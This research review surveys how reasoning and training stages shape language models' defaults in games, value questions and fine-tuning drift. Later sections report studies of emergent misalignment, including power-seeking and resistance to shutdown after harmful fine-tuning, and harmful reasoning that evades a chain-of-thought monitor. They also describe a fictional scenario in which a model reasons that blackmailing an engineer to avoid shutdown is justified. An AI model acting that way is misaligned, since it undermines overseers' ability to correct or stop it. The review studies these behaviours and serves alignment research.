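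Showing the models a single past round removed most of the effect. The textbook theory of repeated games predicts something similar, since players can only reward cooperation that they can see. When Llama-3.3-70B reasoned, it kept its point if it saw no history and contributed it if it saw some, whereas its direct answers were the same either way. Reasoning seems to have made this model more sensitive to the situation rather than more selfish in general. The theory doesn't fit perfectly, because the prompt said that others would see each choice even when the model could see no history.

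Longer histories brought the gap back in some games. In a trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 percent of the time when it answered directly and 6.9 percent when it reasoned. Liu and colleagues note that the written reasoning often lists past betrayals, which may make retaliation easier to justify. But reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemma in the public goods game with the same amount of history, where it contributed 53 percent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

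The content of the reasoning matters too. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on chains of thought that looked ahead to long-term benefits, and its contributions with 80 visible rounds rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent. They chose the training text for its style of reasoning, not its decisions, but 98 percent of it ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

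### Newer models

Tests on models from late 2025 and 2026 don't show a general collapse of cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. Some of this gap may come from differences in their opponents, since the larger models played only against fixed strategies while the smaller ones also played each other.

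Thinking mode made little difference to how often the models cooperated. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it, and the rates for the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were 39.3 and 39.8 percent. In Affonso's analysis, a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its reasoning ability, size or generation. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's Flash models became more cooperative.

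de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, put models through 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. Three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 52 to 57 percent of rounds, compared with 43 to 57 percent for three older models without reasoning. The newer models discriminated sharply between opponents. They cooperated 91 percent of the time with a generous opponent and 18 percent with an exploitative one.

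A control game suggests that the newer models also understood the payoffs better. In this "harmony game", cooperating earns a player more whatever the opponent does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, and the newer ones always did. Even with a smaller thinking budget, the newer models did better than the older ones, so de Melo and colleagues suspect that training accounts for part of the improvement. They compared generations of models, and they call for a test that switches thinking on and off in the same model.

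The last round is the clearest test of a textbook default, because defecting can no longer provoke retaliation. In this round, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous opponents, which is the textbook choice, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3's choice depended on the opponent's reputation and facial expression. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in similar experiments. These reasoning-capable models don't share a default.

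### From even sharing to something else

GPT-4o already had a strong default before it reasoned, giving away exactly half of its points in 99 percent of dictator games. Reasoning therefore can't have pulled it from a neutral starting point toward a generic answer, but it may have replaced one fixed answer with another.

In the public goods game, the ordinary version of Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials and the thinking version in 2. GPT-4o's choices became less uniform with reasoning. With fifteen steps, it contributed a third of the time, and the variance of its choices rose from 0.04 to 0.22, near the maximum of 0.25. This also brought its choices closer to people's. In the meta-analyses that Affonso cites, people cooperated about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributed an average of 37.7 percent of their endowment in public goods games. The comparison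 is rough, because people in many of the public goods games could contribute any amount.

In the dictator game, o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of trials. Its average of 42 points and standard deviation of 18 are what we would expect if it split the points evenly in all the others, so an even split was still its usual answer, though it sometimes gave the selfish textbook answer. DeepSeek-R1 gave about 28 points with hardly any variation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking gave about 32. People typically give 20 to 30, so these two models moved from an even split toward the human average, but their answers probably varied much less than people's do. Their behavior looks more like a majority default than a textbook one.

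R1 also departed from purely selfish play when it could reject an offer. In the ultimatum game, a player who rejects the partner's proposed split leaves both with nothing, so a selfish player should accept any positive amount. DeepSeek-V3 demanded at least 10 points on average, and R1 demanded 22. No single default explains why R1 never contributed to the public good but would lose points rather than accept an unfair split.

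### Human choices or the normative rule

Business decisions offer another test, because people depart from the profit-maximizing choice in well-documented ways. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models nine experiments from operations management, covering inventory, auctions, forecasting and queues. They then added the instruction "Explain your reasoning process first" to see whether Llama-3.3-70B's choices moved closer to people's.

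The match to human answers improved in five of the nine experiments and not in the other four. The improvement came mainly from a better average. The spread of answers, which was the larger problem in many of the experiments, improved much less. When the chains of thought justified the same action round after round, the match to human variation tended to be poorer. People adjust their actions more, often chasing recent results when doing so doesn't improve their payoff.

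One of the successes shows why a closer match to people doesn't rule out a pull toward the normative rule. The model had to order widgets for a shop each day. Each widget cost $1 and sold for $2, leftovers were worthless, and demand was the sum of three dice. Each widget too many lost $1 and each widget too few missed $1 of profit, so the best order was the median demand, 10 or 11.

People order more when they pay for the stock themselves than when customers finance it, although a profit-maximizer would order the same amount either way. Reasoning affected the model's average orders as follows.

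| | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Own financing | 9.20 | 9.96 |
| Customer financing | 7.93 | 9.51 |
| Difference | 1.26 | 0.45 |

The researchers report that both averages moved closer to the human data. The averages also moved closer to the best order, and the human-like difference between the two conditions shrank by almost two thirds. One could therefore describe the same result as more human or more rational. The prompts also told the model to maximize its profit, which already favours the normative answer. The study used models without a thinking mode, so it tests only the effect of the instruction.

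### Fast and slow decisions in people

Li and Shirado took the phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" from a 2012 study of people by Rand, Greene and Nowak. According to *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Rand and his colleagues proposed that people develop a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, and become selfish only when they stop to think. Participants in their experiments tended to cooperate more under conditions that favoured intuition, such as having to decide quickly.

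In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues published a registered replication of the result, with the method and analysis fixed in advance, that combined data from 21 laboratories. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those who had to decide quickly contributed about 10 percentage points more than those who had to wait. But about two thirds of the fast group had missed their deadline, and with everyone included, the fast group contributed 0.4 points less. Leaving out slow participants can create a false effect if people who take longer, perhaps because the game confuses them, also tend to contribute less.

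Time limits may not isolate intuition. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* points out that participants in earlier studies could think for as long as they liked on the instruction screen before a ten-second limit began. When its experiment applied the limit to the instructions, time pressure lowered cooperation. Studies of models have a similar problem when the condition with reasoning "off" still includes some thinking.

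*Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) found that time pressure increased contributions when the game was described as a competition, but not when it was given the standard cooperative description.

Reviews also cast doubt on the original idea. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that 12 of the 27 time-limit studies in an earlier meta-analysis by Rand came from independent groups, and none of those 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation. Its own experiment, designed to get more people to meet the deadline, did find an increase. In 2020, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues combined 82 experiments that encouraged intuition in various ways. They found a small positive effect on cooperation overall, but it disappeared when they left out six experiments that told people to rely on emotion.

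The human evidence therefore doesn't explain the models' behavior well. Deliberation may affect people's answers in moral dilemmas, but its average effect on their cooperation is small and may be zero, while fifteen steps of reasoning cut GPT-4o's cooperation by 63 percentage points. Li and Shirado attribute the generous answers given without reasoning to RLHF, and suggest that reasoning techniques carry over patterns from competitive problems such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They didn't test either idea.

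## Training-stage comparisons: where the narrowing comes from

Li and Shirado's two guesses about GPT-4o both attribute its answers to training. A pull toward a default could also have other sources, and the competing explanations imply different results when reasoning is switched off.

One explanation is that the reasoning itself causes the narrowing. A model that has to state reasons may start with the arguments people write most often, then choose whatever answer they support. If so, direct answers should be more varied than reasoned ones, or further from the default. Psychologists have tested a similar idea on people.

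Training may cause the narrowing in three ways. RLVR may teach a model to settle on one answer, and preference training, such as RLHF, may narrow its answers to the kinds raters favour. Some developers also train models on written principles, which the models may recall when they reason about a hard case.

| Suggested cause | What should happen to the default with reasoning off |
|---|---|
| Common arguments come up first | It weakens or disappears |
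| RLVR rewards one right answer | It mostly remains |
| Preference training favours well-rated responses | It remains |
| The model recalls written principles | It weakens if the model learned them through chains of thought, and remains if it learned them from documents or direct answers |

The prediction for RLVR includes the word "mostly" because RLVR shapes the chain of thought as well as the answer, so part of the habit may depend on the written reasoning.

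### Blocking the chain of thought

Karouzos and colleagues tested these predictions on Olmo 3 by measuring how much the model's answers varied. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Their main measure represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, then averages the distance between pairs of answers. They removed the chains of thought first, so the measure covers only the final answers.

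Olmo 3 comes in three lines. The Think line learned to reason by imitating about 2.3 million chains of thought from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the Think model after this imitation stage and was trained further on direct answers from a wider range of sources. Both then went through preference training and RLVR. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without imitation or preference training. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

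| Line | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The researchers blocked the chain of thought by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they went straight to the answer. Accuracy on harder mathematics and coding tasks fell sharply, which shows that the intervention changed how the models worked. But the diversity of their answers hardly changed after any of the three stages. The loss of diversity is therefore in the trained weights, and a user can't undo it by turning reasoning off.

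Story writing was a partial exception, with diversity rising by 0.046 when the models wrote without reasoning first. The base model scored 0.54 and the final Think model 0.20, so blocking the reasoning recovered about 14 percent of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reasoning imposes an implicit template on the story. This resembles the idea that common arguments come up first, although stories don't need arguments. The only other gain was 0.025, on a test of following format instructions.

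A model's answers can become less diverse without losing values. On PRISM, a set of questions about values and contested topics from people in 75 countries, the Think line lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity. Yet contradictions still outweighed agreement on a separate measure, which checks whether pairs of answers contradict or support each other. The answers had become similar in content overall while still making incompatible claims. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected several genuine viewpoints or plain inconsistency, or which views had disappeared.

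Some of the lost diversity was also undesirable, because it consisted of mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the narrowing on one coding test remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. On the format test, 83 percent remained. Nobody can make this correction for a question about values, because there is no agreed set of wrong answers to remove.

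The experiment is evidence against common arguments being the main cause of narrowing, at least in this one family of 7-billion-parameter models. It is much weaker evidence about where answers end up, which reasoning can shift on its own, as it did for two Llama models in Liu and colleagues' games. The idea that common arguments cause such shifts is still a conjecture. To support it, a study would have to measure how often each argument appears in the training data and then check whether reasoning moves the model toward the more frequent one. Replacing the reasoning with filler text would also help, because it keeps the extra length but removes the arguments.

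### Imitation comes before the rewards

The largest loss in the table comes from imitation, a cause not included in any of the four explanations. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the Think line's narrow set of teachers. The Instruct line fits that account, because it started from the narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity after training on more sources. However, the new data also left out the chains of thought and added other kinds of task.

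Imitation can also set which stance a model's answers tend to take. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points in their training. GPT-4o classified each response as supportive, neutral or opposed. When a small Llama model was trained to imitate WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first tenth of training. When the same base model was trained to imitate Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15 instead.

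The examples leaned the same way: about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up a default from them that nobody chose.

RLVR looks like a minor cause by comparison. It slightly increased diversity in the Think line and slightly reduced it in the Instruct line, and the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of theirs. The effect was larger where the reward was narrow. On school mathematics, reinforcement learning in the Instruct line removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity. The RL-Zero models kept 88 percent when rewarded for working code and 99 percent when rewarded for following format instructions.

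These figures don't rule out RLVR as a cause of the narrowing, though. The RL-Zero models wrote stories no better than the base model did, so the training may have left their open-ended answers largely unchanged. The Think line's two teachers were reasoning models, and RLVR could have narrowed the teachers' answers before Olmo was trained on them. The same uncertainty affects Ni and colleagues' results on human disagreement, since most of their RLVR models were also trained to imitate other models.

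The evidence that RLVR narrows reasoning is stronger for problems with a right answer. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train two models that answer questions about images, and measured how much ten chains of thought for the same question differed. Diversity fell sharply within the first 20 training steps, before the models had seen much of the data. In a separate comparison, RLVR-trained models were more accurate than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both were given several attempts. On a geometry problem, for example, a trained model kept trying to solve equations, while its base model also tried checking possible answers.

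The two results are compatible because Tian and colleagues measured the variety of reasoning, while Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of final answers. The RLVR explanation depends on a habit learned on geometry carrying over to a question about immigration or family duty, and neither study shows that it does.

### How preference training can turn a majority into a default

The first reason to suspect that preference training causes the narrowing is mathematical. RLHF usually maximizes a reward, which represents how highly people would rate a response, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If two answers differ in reward by Δ, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the better-rated answer over the other by e^(βΔ), where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

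A slight preference can then become a near-certainty without any reasoning. If two answers are equally likely at first and differ in reward by 0.1, the better-rated one rises to 62 percent of responses when β is 5, 88 percent when it is 20, and more than 99 percent when it is 50.

The slight preference could have several sources. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that raters systematically favour familiar text, so a conventional answer may earn a higher reward than an unusual one of the same quality. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that the form of the penalty makes models overweight majority opinions. Either would make models default to majority views even if they never reason explicitly.

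Narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some combinations of model and dataset produce answers that are too varied rather than too uniform. But where narrowing occurs, it can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even spread over several options. The models could describe that spread correctly, yet more than 94 percent of calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the odds in favour of that option were over a million to one, too lopsided for any available temperature setting to correct.

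Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how one-sided training affects values. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as collectivism versus individualism. They trained models toward one end using imitation, RLHF or DPO, a related preference method, and tested them on new questions. The models answered without reasoning first.

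In one experiment, the researchers simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random share of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, RLHF had these effects on Llama-3.1:

| Training questions favouring the trained side | New questions on which the model chose that side |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 75% | 93% |
| 55% | 70% |

A three-to-one majority had the same effect as unanimity. The reward model, which learns to predict the ratings, had learned the majority's view and applied it almost everywhere, which is a majority default in the strict sense. With the strongest penalty, the language model chose the trained side only about half the time, whatever the split. The percentages are rough because after RLHF the models often put less than half of their probability on the two permitted answer letters.

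How much of this happens in ordinary training is less clear. Bhatia and colleagues also applied preference training to their models, using two popular datasets, and concluded that it rarely changes the stances set by imitation. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets differ mostly in style, so training on them teaches a model little about which stance to take. The conclusion is a little too strong, because one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, though many of the other shifts were around 0.1 or less. Preference training can clearly create a default when the ratings favour one side, but in practice it may often amplify defaults that come from imitation.

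### Losing the ability to take the other side

A default matters less if the user can easily override it. A model might favour individual autonomy when it knows nothing about the user, yet argue for family duty when asked. Dierking and colleagues also tested steerability, counting a question as steerable if the model chose the individualist option when told to prioritize autonomy and the collectivist option when told to prioritize the group.

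Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88 percent of the questions. This fell to 27 percent after 48 updates of one-sided imitation and to 0.9 percent by the end. The model chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. Steerability fell just as much on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. DPO had a milder effect on GPT-4.1 mini, which stayed steerable on more than 80 percent of the questions with the strongest penalty but on less than 25 percent with the weakest.

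The collapse was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full compliance with the instruction and 4 meant neutrality. When Llama was told to take the side that training had opposed, its average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so it still argued for that side, but less firmly. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate how far a model has lost a perspective.

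On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize which option matched the instruction. The share of questions on which it could match both descriptions to the right options fell from 76 to 11 percent. The researchers then trained it briefly on this matching task alone. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90 percent, and the model largely kept its trained default. Some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the steering and matching prompts. The experiment also doesn't establish that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. But the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had hidden the other perspective rather than erased it.

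### Training toward a target mix

Dierking and colleagues propose changing the training objective to prevent a default from becoming so one-sided. The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, such as half individualist and half collectivist, and training adds a penalty when the model's mix departs from it. A setting called η controls that penalty, with smaller values making it stricter.

In theory, this stops a small difference in reward from eliminating the less favoured view. In the two-answer example above, the better-rated answer approaches 100 percent of responses as β grows. With the new penalty, a half-and-half target and η set to 1, it approaches only 52.5 percent. The penalty changes how often each perspective appears, while the ordinary reward still determines which responses are favoured within each perspective. A large enough gap in reward can still leave one perspective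 with a very small share of responses.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to rate each response on a seven-point scale between the two perspectives. In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded a small Llama model for taking one side of one value dimension and set a target mix for another. They measured the distance to the target with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

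| Dimension with a target mix | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to hierarchy | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Individualism | 1.12 | 0.67 |

The distance fell by 59 percent in one run and 40 percent in the other, while the reward still had its intended effect on the other dimension. In the individualism run, the share of neutral answers fell from 24 percent to 14 percent, although the target had none.

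Because the method pools ratings over many questions, a model can meet the target without mixing values on any one question, for example by being wholly individualist about work and wholly collectivist about family. The researchers argue that a mix across questions is the more natural goal, since users don't benefit when a model changes its stance each time they repeat a question. They did not test whether models trained this way remain steerable, although the loss of steerability was the more serious problem in their earlier experiments.

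### Training on written principles

Developers also choose some defaults deliberately. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies. A model first received a request along with the relevant policy, and wrote a chain of thought and an answer that referred to the policy. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the model on the remaining request, chain of thought and answer, so that it learned to recall the policy without being shown it. The company then used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that had access to the policies.

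In the published example, a user sends an encoded message asking how a pornography site can take payments that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Since the model learned the policy through chains of thought, blocking them should weaken the policy's influence, though training on the answers could preserve some of it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes later work that uses the same approach to teach a stronger model's policy reasoning to a weaker one.

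OpenAI's account covers requests that might be unsafe, not dilemmas or cultural values. The closest experiment on values is by Wang and colleagues, who used almost the same procedure with written national norms and found that the norms added little.

Anthropic's principles are much broader. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and state that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". A model trained this way could give similar answers to many moral questions because it applies the same text to all of them. Its default would then be its developer's stated view, which might not match that of a textbook, a Western population or a majority.

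*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with this kind of training at Anthropic, which tested models in fictional scenarios that tempt an AI to blackmail someone or sabotage a rival. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

Training on ethical reasoning reduced misbehaviour more than training on examples of good conduct alone. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the transcripts also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.

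Anthropic had turned extended thinking off in the transcripts and the advice data, so the reasons appeared in the visible answer. Written principles can therefore shape a model's behaviour without a private chain of thought, and a default learned this way should remain when a user turns thinking off. This means that turning thinking off can't show whether a default came from written principles or from preference training.

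Models may also not fully adopt the principles. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that models fall back on what they learned in pretraining when a situation is outside their safety training. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This gives some support to the idea that common text shapes a model's defaults, though the relevant text is fiction about AIs rather than moral argument.

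Both companies show that training on principles changes behavior that nearly everyone would judge the same way. It may also pull answers to contested questions toward one position, but that is still a conjecture. Testing it would require training versions of one model with and without the principles, then asking each the same value questions with thinking on and off.

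## Fine-tuning experiments: does reasoning hold a model's values steady?

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to improve its answers to medical questions. Fine-tuning can also change the model's inclinations on subjects not covered in the examples. If the model then reasons before it answers, the reasoning may reflect the new inclination or lead back to the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning.

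If reasoning returned a fine-tuned model to its earlier behaviour, that would be a pull toward the default set by the developer's earlier training, rather than toward WEIRD, textbook or majority values. Someone who saw only the reasoned answers also couldn't tell that the model had changed.

### Harmful advice in rising doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with a thinking mode. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the model on the same 6,000 medical questions. Some copies learned from correct answers, some from subtly harmful ones, and the rest from a mixture. None of the training examples contained reasoning.

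The test questions were unrelated to medicine. The main set covered 30 situations, each worded six ways, in which a model could gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. Only declining counted as an aligned answer, so a hedge counted against the model. A second set of the same size tested whether the model accepted being stopped or modified, and a smaller one tested whether it refused harmful requests. Another language model classified the answers.

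Kaplan compared each copy with the one trained only on correct advice, so that any difference comes from the harmful answers rather than from fine-tuning in general. The first two rows below show the percentage-point change in aligned answers about self-interest.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
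| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Internal power-seeking reading, share of full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

When 75 percent of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Qwen's aligned answers fell by 30 points with reasoning off and by about 1 point with it on, even though the weights were the same. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no thinking mode, behaved much like Qwen with reasoning off. Its aligned answers fell by 19 points at 75 percent harmful data and by 31 points at 100 percent.

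The last row comes from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. Kaplan used a published method to find the direction in which activations differ between responses that show power-seeking and responses that don't, then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model in that direction. With 75 percent harmful training data, the model moved 71 percent as far as it did with entirely harmful data. Kaplan concludes that the model had learned the new disposition all along and that reasoning kept it out of the answers.

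The internal readings add less support than they seem to. Kaplan took them from the prompt alone, with reasoning off, so it isn't surprising that they match the direct answers. They also shift with any kind of fine-tuning. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading without making the answers less aligned, and the harmful content then moved it about half as far. Comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off gives better evidence.

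The exact size of the drift is uncertain too. Kaplan measured the 75 percent model without reasoning in three experiments and found drops of 30, 21 and 23 points. All three are far larger than the drop with full reasoning.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may produce a similar pattern. With reasoning off, the copy trained only on correct advice refused harmful requests at a rate 31 percentage points lower than the original model. With reasoning on, the drop was 9 points, which is within the noise for a test of 35 requests. Kaplan had not planned this comparison, but it matters in practice because many companies train models on ordinary data and few do so on harmful advice.

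### How much reasoning it takes

To find out how much reasoning is needed to remove the drift, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and had the model answer immediately. The table again shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers about self-interest.

| Reasoning allowed (tokens) | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% harmful | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
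| 100% harmful | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |

In the 75 percent model, 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four fifths of the drift, even though the model had not finished reasoning in 87 percent of those runs. In the fully harmful model, the same amount removed about half of the drift, and more than 1,024 tokens brought no further improvement.

Replacing the reasoning with filler can show whether the effect comes from the arguments in the reasoning or just from having some text before the answer. Kaplan first tried a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the model's answers were then about the trip. Kaplan then used either a row of dots or the sentence "Let me think about this carefully before answering", repeated to fill 256 tokens.

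In this experiment, the 75 percent model drifted 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 with either filler and 5 with its own reasoning. Filler removed about 45 percent as much drift as real reasoning did. Real reasoning clearly reduced drift more than filler, but it is less clear that filler reduces drift at all, because it differed detectably from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons, and Kaplan added these comparisons after seeing the data.

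### Why the drift disappears

Part of the effect is due to a ceiling on scores. Reasoning makes every version of the model more aligned, including the one trained on correct advice, and when all versions score near 100 percent, their scores can't differ much. Kaplan argues that a ceiling can't account for a drop of 30 points.

By a rough calculation, the ceiling could account for about 18 of the 29 points of drift that reasoning removed. In the model trained on correct advice, reasoning raised the share of aligned answers from 87.8 to 96.6 percent, multiplying the odds of an aligned answer by about 3.9. If reasoning multiplied the odds equally for the 75 percent model, its share would rise from 57.4 to about 84 percent, leaving a drift of 12 points. The measured drift was 1 point. On this assumption, the ceiling explains more of the reduction than Kaplan's discussion suggests, but something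 else must explain the rest.

One possible explanation is a mismatch between training and testing. The medical examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than those it gives after a chain of thought. If so, filling the reasoning phase with anything, even dots, should partly restore the old behaviour.

Other fine-tuning experiments show that learned behaviour can depend on such superficial cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and computer code with hidden security flaws. Training on the flawed code alone makes the model give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. After training on the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to such questions were misaligned. But when the prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python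 string, as in code, the rate rose to 22 percent for a model whose training data was 20 percent flawed code.

In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A chain of thought may have the opposite effect to the word "fishing" by making the prompt look less like the training examples. This is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which tested it.

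The other possible explanation is that reasoning reactivates the developer's earlier safety training, which would explain why the model's own reasoning works better than filler. Kaplan also checked whether the model argued for the self-interested option and then gave an acceptable answer, and found this in under 2 percent of replies. In the fully harmful model, the reverse mismatch was more common, with aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 replies. This check is coarse because Kaplan had tested the classifier only on answers, not on reasoning.

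Kaplan proposes to distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning on the same harmful answers with reasoning included. If the mismatch is responsible, the drift should then also appear with reasoning on.

Once 90 percent of the training data was harmful, the reasoned answers drifted too. The exact threshold is uncertain because Kaplan trained only one model at each of 90, 95 and 99 percent.

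The near-zero result at 75 percent may also slightly understate the drift. In the main experiments, if the model used all 8,000 of its allowed tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the reply and asked again. In the experiment that forced an answer instead, a drift of about 4 points remained even after 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and it was larger in the runs that Kaplan cut off. The longest deliberations may therefore show more drift.

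These results come from two small models that Kaplan deliberately changed, only one of which can reason. Kaplan also kept only questions whose aligned answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, which excludes contested questions of value such as whether a daughter should put her parents' wishes before her own.

Dierking and colleagues trained models toward individualism or collectivism. Asking those models the same questions with reasoning on would show whether the trained values hold or the earlier default returns. If the default returned, reasoning could undo even changes the developer wanted, such as giving more weight to family duty.

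### When reasoning carries the new inclination

A 2025 study by Chua and colleagues seems at first to contradict Kaplan. As Kaplan describes it, they fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on subtly harmful medical advice with its reasoning off, and it still gave misaligned answers when tested with reasoning on. The reasoning before those answers often looked like a harmless justification, and a model monitoring it for signs of misalignment missed the problem.

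The two results are compatible, because Chua and colleagues used only entirely correct or entirely harmful training data. When all of its training data was harmful, Kaplan's model also gave misaligned answers after reasoning. Chua and colleagues didn't test their model with reasoning off, so their results can't show how much worse its direct answers would have been.

Model size could still matter, since Chua and colleagues found much weaker effects in an 8-billion-parameter model than in the 32-billion-parameter one. Reasoning may remove less of the drift in large models than it did in Kaplan's 9-billion-parameter Qwen, or the larger model may have learned more from the harmful data. Nobody has run Kaplan's series of doses on a large model.

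A model can also reason its way to a harmful act without harmful fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues published samples of model outputs from the fictional blackmail scenario, where an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. In one sample, the model reasons that a shutdown would prevent it from pursuing its assigned goal. It acknowledges that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail but concludes that the stakes justify it.

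The second sample comes from a model that Anthropic trained to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas. The model lists blackmail as the first of five options, rejects it as manipulative, and accepts the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it. Both models deliberated at some length, but they differed in what they had learned to count as a good reason. Reasoning can therefore restore a safe default only if earlier training has established one for that kind of situation.

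### Turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model

Training a model to reason is a kind of fine-tuning, and it can change the model's behaviour in unintended ways. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones across six areas, including toxicity, stereotyping, privacy and ethical judgment. All were open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

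The reasoning models fell into three groups by training method. Some were trained to imitate examples of written reasoning, some were trained with reinforcement learning, and some were distilled, meaning they were small models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

In the ethics test, the models read short descriptions of what someone did and had to answer "wrong" or "not wrong". In one description, the narrator tells a frightened little brother that the dentist is going to hurt. The table shows the averages for ordinary prompts, which were not meant to provoke bad behaviour.

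| Model type | Ethics: correct | Ethics: refused | Toxicity score | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 0.5% | 17.7% | 4.9% |
| Imitation | 25.7% | 82.7% | 41.9% | 4.5% |
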